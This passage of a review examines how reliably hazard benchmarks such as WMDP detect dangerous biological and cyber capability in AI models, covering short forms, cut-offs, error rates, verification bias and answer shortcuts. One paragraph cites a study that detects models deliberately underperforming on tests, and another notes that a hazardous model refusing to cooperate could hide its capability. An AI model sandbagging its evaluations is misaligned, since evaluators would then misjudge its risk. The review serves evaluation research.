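*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reduced benchmarks to fixed short forms. It used the results of earlier models to group questions with similar difficulty and ability requirements, then kept one question from each group and weighted it by the size of the group. It used item response theory to predict the answers to the omitted questions. With 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, its estimates were within about 2 points of the full score on average. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reduced six benchmarks with a total of 28,632 questions to less than 3% of that number. It reconstructed each benchmark's score with a typical error of 1.24 points,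 but it drew on results from more than 5,000 models, and no comparable set of results exists for hazard suites.

An adaptive test uses the model's earlier answers to choose each new question. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to medical questions. The program starts with a random question and estimates the model's ability from the answer. It then picks the unused question that gives the most information at that ability level, updates the estimate, and repeats until it reaches a fixed number of questions, between 50 and 500.

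Spagliardi and colleagues tried both approaches and found that adaptive testing needed at least 80% fewer questions on every benchmark where they could reach a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full results. They measured whether the models were in the right order, not how far off each score was. A short form that scored every model 8 points too low would still rank them perfectly, but it could mislead an evaluator who has to compare a score with a cut-off.

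The errors reported for short forms are differences from the full benchmark's score, so they don't include the full benchmark's own sampling error. A short form's score is subject to both errors.

### Stronger and altered models

Developers mostly run hazard suites on new models, which are often stronger than any model used to build the short form. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks under two conditions. In one, they split the models at random, so the test models resembled the calibration models. In the other, they calibrated each method on the weakest half of the models and tested it on the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in points with 50, 100 and 200 questions.

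| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 / 3.3 / 2.1 | 4.6 / 3.1 / 2.0 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 / 2.1 / 1.5 | 13.6 / 12.1 / 11.1 |
| Method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 / 2.1 / 1.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 / 2.5 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 / 2.3 / 1.8 | 4.0 / 2.8 / 2.0 |

The regression predicts a model's full score from its score on the sample, using the relationship between the two in earlier models. It works well on similar models but fails badly on stronger ones, and adding questions hardly helps because the error comes from that relationship. The last method also predicts answers to the questions outside the sample, but then corrects those predictions using its errors on the sampled questions. It was the only method to beat the plain average on stronger models, but its advantage almost disappeared with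 200 questions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a random sample twice as large beats every method, even on similar models. Their average results support this for stronger models but not for similar ones, where the regression with 50 questions (2.9) did better than a plain average of 100 (3.3). The result on stronger models matters more for hazard testing.

Maia Polo and colleagues were more optimistic about new models, since most of their methods still worked on the most recent quarter of their models. But some of those models were only weeks newer than the calibration models, which made this a much milder test. The researchers warn that a rapid rise in capabilities may cause errors, and they recommend updating the short form regularly. Newer methods don't remove this problem. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports smaller errors than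 *tinyBenchmarks*, but its method also learns from earlier models' results.

Short forms work because a model that answers one question correctly usually answers certain others correctly too. Deliberately altering a model, through unlearning or specialised training, can break that pattern. The closest evidence is a test by Maia Polo and colleagues on 40 models fine-tuned for fields such as code, biology or finance. Short forms chosen with item response theory became only slightly less accurate, while those chosen directly from patterns of right and wrong answers lost more accuracy. *Anchor Points* (2023), an earlier method of the second kind, also generalised poorly to unusual models.

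Those 40 models had gained specialist knowledge, and none had undergone unlearning. After Li and colleagues applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B, it scored almost as well as before on college biology but near chance on virology. A short form with few virology questions could easily miss such a loss. It could just as easily miss a gain in a model fine-tuned on virology, which would be more dangerous. For altered models, running the full suite would be safer.

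### Scores for each step of a threat chain

WMDP's totals can hide a weak step because some steps have very few questions, but giving every step the same number of questions would not solve the problem. Suppose a suite has 20 four-choice questions on each of five steps in an attack. One model scores about 61% on every step, while another scores 70% on four steps and 25%, the level expected from guessing, on the fifth. Both total 61%, but only the first does better than guessing on all five steps. A third model might score 25% on four steps and 100% on the fifth. Its total would be only 40%, yet it could seriously help an attacker who was stuck on the fifth step.

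Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of an ability separately. In their review, 61.2% of the benchmarks defined an ability with several components. Shortening a suite at random makes separate measurement harder because it can remove every question on a component. For example, a random 100 of WMDP's 2,225 cybersecurity questions would contain no reconnaissance questions about 38% of the time.

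Choosing the most informative questions can make a short test worse at detecting new hazardous abilities. Spagliardi and colleagues discarded questions on which the models hardly differed, which is reasonable for ranking those models. But if every current model fails the questions on a certain step, an evaluator needs to keep those questions, because the first model to answer them correctly would have a new and possibly dangerous ability.

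The remedy is to set a minimum number of questions for each step. WMDP cost over $200,000 for 4,157 questions, or at least $48 each. At that price, an invented threat chain with eight steps would need roughly the following, assuming independent questions and accuracy of about 60%:

| Aim for each step | Questions per step | Total for eight steps | Cost of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguish 60% accuracy from guessing | 30 | 240 | $12,000 |
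| Interval of ±10 points | 92 | 736 | $35,000 |
| Interval of ±5 points | 369 | 2,952 | $142,000 |

For rule-out, 30 questions per step may be enough to show whether a model does much better than guessing, but ranking similar models on each step would take hundreds. If the errors are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the eight 95% intervals misses the true score, so an evaluator should be cautious about a single surprising step.

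These costs are small compared with that of a laboratory trial, although difficult troubleshooting questions like those in VCT would probably cost more to write. Finding enough safe questions may be harder than paying for them, particularly for sensitive steps such as releasing a biological agent.

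## Setting a cut-off and counting the errors

Even with a precise score, an evaluator has to decide which scores should cause concern. Once they have chosen a cut-off, they can count the suite's errors by comparing its results with those of a criterion, as medical researchers do for diagnostic tests.

### Four proportions from one table

Suppose evaluators have given 40 models both a suite and a more direct test, such as an uplift trial. The figures in this example are invented. The more direct test identifies 10 of the models as hazardous. With the cut-off at 60%, the suite flags 9 of those 10 and 12 of the other 30.

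| | Hazardous | Not hazardous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The table gives four proportions:

- Sensitivity is 0.90, since the suite flags 9 of the 10 hazardous models.
- Specificity is 0.60, since it leaves 18 of the 30 harmless models unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that are hazardous: 9/21, or 0.43.
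- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged models that are harmless: 18/19, or 0.95.

An evaluator with a new model knows its score but not whether it is hazardous, so they need the predictive values. In this example, a flagged model is slightly more likely to be harmless than hazardous, while only about 1 in 20 unflagged models is hazardous. The suite is therefore much better at ruling out hazardous capability than at confirming it.

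These proportions are uncertain because the samples are small. The 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity runs from about 0.60 to 0.98, so the suite might miss anywhere from 2% to 40% of hazardous models. The interval for specificity runs from 0.42 to 0.75.

A single summary figure can hide the errors that matter most. The suite classifies 27 of the 40 models correctly (68%), but a procedure that never flagged anything would classify 30 correctly (75%) and miss every hazardous model. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar problem with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. They studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 score of 0.690, higher than 5 of the 21 real models they tested scored. Bossuyt, Reitsma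 and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a reporting standard for studies of medical tests, ask researchers to publish the whole table and the precision of each estimate, which lets readers see such problems.

### Predictive values and the mix of models

Predictive values depend on the share of models that are hazardous, which epidemiologists call the prevalence:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

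Negative predictive value = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) / (specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence)

With sensitivity at 0.90 and specificity at 0.60, the results are:

| Share of models that are hazardous | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.997 |
| 25% (the example) | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.77 | 0.80 |

If 2% of 1,000 models were hazardous, the suite would flag 18 of the 20 hazardous models and 392 harmless ones. If 60% were hazardous, one in five unflagged models would be hazardous. Nobody knows which percentage applies to the next leading model. But if more models become hazardous as capabilities improve, a low score will become less reassuring even if the suite's error rates stay the same.

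Likelihood ratios measure how much the suite's result changes the odds that a model is hazardous. A low score multiplies those odds by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is 0.10/0.60, or one sixth. In the example, the odds fall from 1:3 before testing to 1:18 afterwards. A high score multiplies the odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.90/0.40, or 2.25, so it is weak evidence that the model is hazardous.

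### Moving the cut-off

The evaluators could have chosen a different cut-off for the same 40 models. Which of the four cut-offs is best depends on how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed hazard. The last column of this table shows the values for which each cut-off is best.

| Cut-off | Hazardous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cheapest if one miss costs as much as |
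|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 of 10 | 21 of 30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | more than 9 false alarms |
| 60% | 1 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 3.5 to 9 |
| 70% | 3 of 10 | 5 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.3 to 3.5 |
| 80% | 6 of 10 | 1 of 30 | 0.40 | 0.97 | fewer than 1.3 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the share of harmless models flagged on the horizontal. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a useless suite and 1 for a perfect one. Joining the four points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.85. The area covers every possible cut-off, including many no evaluator would use, so for rule-out an evaluator should look at the part of the curve where sensitivity is high.

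A missed hazard could mean releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. A false alarm might lead to an unnecessary trial, a delayed release, or restrictions on legitimate biologists. It may also have legal consequences, since Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. People will disagree about how serious each error is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some may be more willing than others to accept unnecessary audits, or to accept too little scrutiny of a dangerous system.

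In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that if a missed hazard is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release a model only when the odds that it is hazardous are at most 1 to L. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who sets L at 100. In the invented example, an unflagged model still has odds of 1 to 18, well above that regulator's limit of 1 to 100. A low score divides the odds by six, so it would be enough on its own only if fewer than about 6% of the models tested were hazardous.

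An evaluator can also use two cut-offs and send the models in between for further tests. In the example, cut-offs of 50% and 80% would clear 9 models, all harmless, and flag 5, of which 4 are hazardous. The other 26 would need more testing. In a similar procedure in radiology, a program clears the lowest-scoring mammograms. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) sets the program's threshold to clear half of the cancer-free cases and reports that the radiologists' sensitivity fell by at most 0.002. Evaluators of hazard suites have no comparable set of confirmed cases for setting their lower cut-off.

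Follow-up tests reduce false alarms but cannot catch hazardous models that the suite has cleared. Suppose that, among the models the suite flags, expert red-teaming catches 90% of the hazardous ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones. The two stages together would have a specificity of 0.96 but a sensitivity of only 0.81. An evaluator who plans a second stage should therefore set the first cut-off lower than they would if the suite were the only test.

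### Ways of choosing a cut-off

Evaluators can only compare consequences like this if they have results for hazardous models. They usually don't, so they have to base the cut-off on something else.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes two starting points for setting a cut-off: the level of capability at which the risk becomes unacceptable, and a baseline such as what attackers can already do. In the paper's example, a software developer attacks critical infrastructure from the inside, and the threshold is that the model writes code that spreads through the network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. That threshold is close to the harm itself. A particular percentage on a question set is much harder to justify, because someone would have to show what an attacker could do with a model that gets that score.

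An evaluator could use human experts as a convenient baseline and flag any model that scores at least as well as their average. But a model with much less expertise might still help a beginner, which is a particular problem with a test as hard as VCT. The experts' average is also only an estimate. If 20 experts took a test and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the average would be about ±7 points.

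Evaluators could instead base the cut-off on models they believe are harmless. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used this method to detect a different problem, models that deliberately underperform on a test. The researchers set the cut-off to flag 10% of 171 genuine models, which fixed the specificity at about 90%. Sensitivity depended heavily on the type of underperformance. With plain instructions, the test caught 10 of 11 runs in the "targeted" condition but only 2 of 11 in the "uniform" condition.

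This method is practical because harmless models are easier to find than hazardous ones, but it leaves the sensitivity unknown. If the evaluators in the invented example accepted 3 false alarms among the 30 harmless models, the cut-off would fall between 70% and 80%, and the suite would miss 3 to 6 of the 10 hazardous ones.

A related option is to set the cut-off at the score of one model that has passed a full trial, and to clear any later model that scores no higher. This is risky because two models with the same total score can differ greatly on the step where attackers usually get stuck.

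Whichever method they use, evaluators need a safety margin for sampling error. Suppose they consider a true score of 60% dangerous. On a test of 100 independent questions, a model whose true score is 60% would score below 60% about half the time. To flag such models 95% of the time, the evaluators would have to lower the cut-off to about 52%. With 1,273 questions, about 58% would be enough. If they expect the model to gain 5 points before the next test, they should subtract those from the cut-off too. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* similarly recommends testing within a margin of the critical level, so that evaluators can see a model approaching it.

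The paper also advises settling the threshold during the design phase, because a dispute is much more damaging once the results are in. Choosing it later can also inflate the measured sensitivity. An evaluator who had seen the results for the 40 models could choose the 50% cut-off and report a sensitivity of 1.00, but the sensitivity would probably be lower on new models because the cut-off was chosen to fit the old ones. Bossuyt and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say whether they specified each cut-off in advance.

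### The shortage of independent hazardous models

A suite that has caught every hazardous model so far may still miss the next one. If its true sensitivity is s, the chance that it catches n independent hazardous models in a row is sⁿ. To claim a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs the suite to catch enough models in a row that a suite with 95% sensitivity would do so less than 5% of the time. This takes 59 models, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. Even one miss raises the required number substantially.

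| Sensitivity claimed, with 95% confidence | Hazardous models needed, no misses | Hazardous models needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Kaur uses the same formula for harmful outputs. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, evaluators need 299 prompts to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one. Writing that many prompts takes a few weeks, but evaluators cannot produce 59 independent hazardous models at will. If they had only 10 such models and the test missed none of them, they could claim a sensitivity of at least 74%.

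Models are also far from independent. Developers release several versions of the same model, train small models on the outputs of large ones, and often use similar data. Suppose an evaluator found 60 hazardous models in 12 families of five, and the correlation between results within a family was 0.5. The design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 60 models would provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones. Even if the proxy test flagged all 60, the result would support a sensitivity of only about 86%. Kaur warns that treating the 60 models as 20 independent ones is an approximation, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which represents the correlation directly.

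Wang and colleagues' results show that a correlation from a small group of models can be misleading. Among 7 models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out one developer's models changed the correlation for the full group to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer.

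No one appears to have published the sensitivity or specificity of WMDP, VCT or any other hazard suite against a more direct criterion. The error rates in this section are therefore illustrative, and the real ones may be higher or lower.

Developers could estimate a test's sensitivity by running it on positive controls, which are models known to have the capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Models built as controls may also be easier to detect than models that acquire the capability naturally. A model fine-tuned on virology papers, for example, would probably do well on virology questions whether or not it could guide an experiment.

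*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes one of the few models that have been through both automated benchmarks and a large uplift study. The study had nearly 800 participants and placed the model below Amazon's overall threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. In a validation study, this would count as one harmless model, which can't be used to estimate sensitivity. That label is debatable, because participants showed a meaningful uplift in the radiological part. Amazon also credits its existing safety systems for the results in the other three fields, which suggests that the study measured the safeguards along with the capability.

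### Biases in the count

Even if evaluators assembled enough models, they could get the wrong error rates by choosing or checking the models badly. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), a tool for judging studies of medical tests, asks reviewers to describe the ideal study first and then assess the risk of bias in each real estimate. Reviewers look at how researchers chose the participants, ran the test, established who had the condition and analysed the data. An ideal study of a hazard suite would take every new model over some period, apply a cut-off fixed in advance, and put all the models through the same criterion. The people judging the criterion would not know the suite's results.

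Evaluators are unlikely to pay for a trial of a model that looks harmless, and this causes verification bias. Suppose they ran trials on all 21 flagged models in the example but only 4 of the 19 unflagged ones, chosen at random. There is a 79% chance that those 4 would not include the hazardous model that the suite missed. In that case, the evaluators would report a sensitivity of 9/9, or 1.00, and a specificity of 4/16, or 0.25, when the true figures are 0.90 and 0.60. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same overestimate of sensitivity and underestimate of specificity in medicine.

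Weighting can partly correct this. If each of the 4 unflagged models stands for 4.75 of the 19, the estimated specificity rises to 0.61, but the estimated sensitivity stays at 1.00 because the evaluators never found the missed model. To learn about misses, they would have to run expensive trials on many low-scoring models.

Using a weaker criterion for those models is not a good substitute. In a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans received the standard X-ray examination. For the other 74, the researchers relied on finding no later evidence of a clot. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that giving the better reference test only to patients with positive results can inflate both sensitivity and specificity. The AI equivalent would be running a laboratory trial on the flagged models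 and an afternoon of red-teaming on the rest.

Bossuyt and colleagues emphasise that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the cases it is used on. Suppose that 15 of the 30 harmless models in the example were small, old models that the suite cleared. The suite would have flagged 12 of the 15 larger harmless models, so its specificity for large models would be only 0.20. One of the four large models it did not flag would be hazardous, which gives a negative predictive value of 0.75. An evaluator who relied on the overall negative predictive value of 0.95 would badly underestimate the risk from an unflagged frontier model. A validation study should therefore report results separately for models near the frontier, although this leaves fewer models in each group.

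The criterion can also be wrong. Suppose the trial in the example detects only 80% of truly hazardous models and wrongly labels 10% of harmless ones as hazardous. If the suite had a true sensitivity of 0.90 and its errors were unrelated to the trial's, its sensitivity would appear to be about 0.76 on average. Shared errors make the suite look better than it is. For example, if a hazardous model refuses to cooperate in both the suite and the trial, evaluators will count it as a correct negative.

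*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three methods for correcting estimates of a test's accuracy when the criterion itself makes errors. The methods require the criterion's sensitivity and specificity, and they assume that its errors are independent of the test's errors among cases with the same true status. For hazardous capabilities, nobody knows the criterion's error rates. Refusals would also violate the independence assumption if a capable model refused tasks in both the test and the criterion, because both would then miss its capability.

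The two measures must also be separate. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns of incorporation bias, which arises when the result being tested helps to define who has the disease. If a developer based its official decision that a model is hazardous partly on the suite's score, that decision would be a poor criterion, because the suite would seem to predict it well after helping to determine it.

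Some trials will be inconclusive. If the trial were inconclusive for 2 of the 18 harmless unflagged models, counting both as hazardous would lower the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.75. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with invalid answers from agents. They recalculated the scores twice, counting every invalid answer first as safe and then as a successful attack. Evaluators of a hazard suite could report the same kind of range.

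### Models of how testing detects danger

A two-by-two table treats hazard as fixed, but capabilities grow, and evaluators want to know how soon after a model crosses a danger threshold their tests will notice. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this. It places every capability on a single scale of danger and gives the tests a detection rate r(y) at each level y. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the threshold is y* and the true level has reached y_t, the chance that they have missed the crossing is:

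Chance of a miss = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), integrating from y* to y_t

For example, if a scale runs from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and the detection rate is 0.5 at every level, the chance of having missed the crossing by the time capabilities reach 10 is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If the evaluators lack good tests above level 6 and the rate drops to 0.1 there, the integral becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to 41%. Quadrupling the detection rate between levels 5 and 6 brings the chance of a miss back down to 9%. These figures match Bova and colleagues' results, in which good testing just above the threshold largely made up for weak testing further up. When they moved the threshold past the point where testing weakened, the chance of a miss exceeded 80% in both scenarios.

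A short suite of questions of similar difficulty would have a high detection rate over only a narrow part of this scale. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, evaluators need harder tests to detect further increases in danger.

Bova and colleagues chose their detection rates for illustration and acknowledge that real ones would be hard to measure. Their model also assumes that tests never give false alarms. This is a serious omission because developers who see many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. Bova and colleagues list this danger, which they call motivated reasoning, among the barriers to effective testing. In the 40-model example, a developer who dismissed a flag would be right 57% of the time, which would make a correct warning easy to explain away.

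Kaur's more recent model includes false alarms. It measures the evidence from a clean result in bits, where one bit halves the odds that a model is hazardous:

Evidence per clean result = log₂((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))

Here q₁ is the chance that the test detects a hazardous model, and q₀ is the chance that it flags a harmless one. The 40-model suite, with q₁ at 0.90 and q₀ at 0.40, provides about 2.6 bits. In Kaur's example, a test with rates of 0.90 and 0.10 provides 3.17 bits, while five independent runs of a test with rates of 0.90 and 0.85 provide a total of 2.92 bits. So a high detection rate is not enough if the test also flags most harmless models.

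Running the same suite five times would provide much less than five times the evidence, because each run would miss the same content. Kaur counts runs as independent only if evaluators start from scratch with a different operator or random seed and share nothing between runs. Evaluators also need to measure q₁ with a positive control and estimate q₀. If they can't measure q₀, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, so that any error understates how reassuring a clean result is.

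## Checking whether questions can be answered without the knowledge

A suite will flag harmless models if its questions give away the answers. Evaluators can check for this by showing a model the answer options without the question. If WMDP's options don't give away the answers, the model should score near the 25% expected from guessing.

### Options without questions

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three open models only the answer options from the 1,273 public WMDP biology questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three picked the correct option on 405 questions (31.8%). If their successes had been independent, this would have happened on only about 179 questions, so the models were probably responding to the same features of the options. The researchers labelled these 405 "shortcut" questions and kept the other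 868 as WMDP-Bio Robust.

Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so a model that knew no biology could in principle reach that score. If the cut-off were lower than that, an evaluator could flag a model merely for preferring long answers.

The position of the correct answer can also be a cue. *RippleBench* (2025) contains over 350,000 questions that a program generated from the topics of WMDP's biology questions. The correct answer is option C in 44.1% of them and option D in only 8.1%. This imbalance matters little when researchers compare a model before and after unlearning, but it makes a single score hard to interpret.

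Question writers can prevent both problems. When O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 more questions, they told it which letter should be correct and asked it not to make the correct option the longest.

### Correcting for guessing

O'Brien and colleagues needed the robust subset to test whether removing texts about a subject from the training data prevents a model from learning it. They trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one of them on unfiltered text. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The "weak filter" model had the same main phase, but in the final phase a classifier let some of the flagged documents back in.

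Scores on a multiple-choice test include lucky guesses. The standard correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the c options at random:

Corrected score = (observed score − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c)

Each question has four options, so correcting for guessing changes the unfiltered model's score on all the questions from 52.8% to (0.528 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 37%. The table gives each model's observed score, with the corrected score in brackets.

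| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% (37%) | 73.3% (64%) | 43.2% (24%) |
| Strong filter | 39.9% (20%) | 49.1% (32%) | 34.7% (13%) |
| Weak filter | 41.2% (22%) | 56.8% (42%) | 33.9% (12%) |

Strong filtering removed similar shares of the corrected score on all the questions (46%), the robust ones (47%) and the shortcut ones (50%). So although its apparent effect falls from 12.9 points on all the questions to 8.5 on the robust ones, the corrected scores don't support the conclusion that a third of the effect came from shortcuts. (The strong filter's observed scores are slightly inconsistent, since the two subsets imply 39.3% overall, but this hardly affects the comparison.) Removing biology texts would have made little difference to the shortcut questions if the unfiltered model had answered them purely from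 cues such as length, but it lowered the score on them by 24 points.

The correction is crude. A model that can only rule out two of the four options on each question will guess correctly half the time, and its corrected score will be the same as if it knew a third of the answers. The correction also never changes the order of models on the same test, so it is mainly useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, or for estimating how much knowledge a model has left.

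### Shortcuts and easy questions

Many of the 405 shortcut questions may be easy for a model that knows biology. One published example asks what a certain viral enzyme does. A biologist could recognise the correct option as the only accurate statement without seeing the question. But that option is also the longest of the four, so the models could have picked it for either reason.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examines how models choose when they see only the options. The researchers classified 180 written chains of reasoning on school science questions. Some models used shallow cues, such as picking the number that looked "messiest". More often, models recalled facts, noticed what the options had in common, or tried to infer the missing question. These inferred questions matched the real ones 83% of the time when the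 models chose correctly and 9% when they chose wrongly. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, although these chains passed three standard checks.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, uses a stricter test. It counts a shortcut only if models choose correctly from the options alone and fail to reconstruct the question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models answered 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% met the stricter definition. The 405 WMDP questions did not have to meet this definition, so some of them are probably sound.

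The robust subset may also still contain shortcuts. The published totals imply that the three models would score about 34%, 29% and 27% on it if shown only the answer options. Other models would probably score higher, because the researchers removed the questions that all three had answered correctly this way.

Training can also reveal cues that prompting misses. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct answer from the options alone. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option version of MMLU, its score rose from 23% to 41%, with chance at 10%. It scored 87% on the commonsense test HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a version that other researchers had filtered to remove such cues. These results show that the cues exist, but they don't show that a model uses them when it can also see the question.

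The shortcuts may not matter much for ranking models. O'Brien and colleagues tested seven small models, including their own unfiltered one. Each scored 8 to 10 points lower on the robust subset than on the full set, but the models ranked in the same order on both. The choice of subset matters much more when applying a cut-off score, because 8 to 10 points could easily decide whether a model is flagged.

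An evaluator could distinguish shortcuts from easy questions by giving both the unfiltered and the filtered model only the answer options, without the questions. If both do equally well on a group of questions, the cue in the options probably requires no specialist biology. If the unfiltered model does much better, it is probably using biology knowledge.

### Models that never learned the material

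The filtered models are also useful for checking the suite as a whole. Their training was nearly the same as the unfiltered model's but included far less of the relevant material, so they should score lower on a valid knowledge test but not on general tests. WMDP passes this check, since the weak filter model scored nearly 10 points lower than the unfiltered one on the robust questions but only 1 point lower on MMLU.

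Filtering might have lowered the scores by removing practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained both models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, which they first filtered with the same list of terms. Each model gained about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed almost the same.

This is good evidence that WMDP scores depend on training on certain biology texts, but weaker evidence that they depend on hazardous knowledge, because the filter's list of terms came from the WMDP team's collection of papers, which includes sources for the questions. A filter built from an independent description of the hazard would be a better test. A model trained on filtered data can also still answer from documents that a user supplies.

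Another experiment by the same team suggests that scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. The researchers had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with false information and added the rewritten papers to the training data. They expected the filtered models' scores to fall, but the scores often rose. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that even false biology text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions, and it is hard to see how else learning false facts could have helped.

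### The cloze version

In a cloze test, the model sees the question but not a list of options. For each option, the evaluator calculates how likely the model would be to continue the question with that text:

Score of an option = log probability of its text, given the question / length of the text

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The model cannot compare the options or look for the odd one out, and dividing by length reduces the effect of long answers. The test is only partly open-ended, however, because the model never writes its own answer and chance accuracy is still 25%.

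O'Brien and colleagues adapted 1,076 of the WMDP biology questions to this format. They left out 197 that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with an option like "all of the above". The unfiltered model's score fell to 36.3%, or 15% after correction for guessing, and the filtered models scored at about chance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 72.4% on the full multiple-choice set to 46.3%. The cloze version also changed the ranking of the seven models by swapping three pairs of neighbours, whereas the robust subset left the ranking unchanged.

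A low cloze score is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, because the model may be able to give the answer in different words. Chandak and colleagues tested how well several scoring methods agreed with the true correctness of a model's written answers to mathematics problems. On Scott's π, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26 and cloze only 0.07. Cloze scoring doesn't let a model reason before it answers, which would matter less for factual questions and for simple models like those in *Deep Ignorance*. Evaluators should not rule out a hazardous capability in a modern reasoning model on the basis of a low cloze score.

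### Contamination

A model may have seen a suite's questions and answers before the test. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this risk in initial training, fine-tuning and use after release. A model with web access could also look up the answers during the test.

Learning from the papers behind the questions is different from having seen the questions. If a model has read a virology paper and can answer questions about it, the suite has measured what it was meant to measure. Balepur and colleagues make the same distinction in BenchMarker, which counts a question as contaminated only if the question itself appears online.

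| Precaution | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | The suite's files contain a unique string of characters, so that developers can find them and leave them out of training data | Developers have to search for it, and copies may omit it |
| Private copy | The writers keep some questions or answers secret and compare scores | The secret questions must be as hard as the public ones |
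| Rewritten questions | Evaluators compare scores on original and reworded questions | Rewording can change the difficulty or add mistakes |
| Date check | Evaluators use a model whose training data ends before the suite's release | It is no use for models trained later |

Contamination is unlikely to be the main reason for the models' WMDP scores on the options alone. Llama 3.3 scored highest of the three, and its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP was published online in March 2024. Comparing dates can't rule out contamination in newer models, because their training data may include WMDP.

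Searching the training data directly requires full access to it and can miss paraphrased questions, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), a reworded version of a commonsense test. Rewording questions can also introduce errors. When Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to correct the writing errors in TruthfulQA questions, between 56% and 68% of the new versions contained a new error.

It is unclear how much contamination inflates scores. In Balepur and colleagues' audit of 12 benchmarks, models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that the toolkit found online and 75% on the rest, but some of that gap may exist because questions from widely published exams are easier. They conclude that models tend to score higher on contaminated questions, but this was true of only 4 of the 12 benchmarks, and removing those questions did not change the order of the 10 models. The toolkit also misses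 many contaminated questions, which would make any difference harder to detect. None of the 12 benchmarks was a hazard suite.

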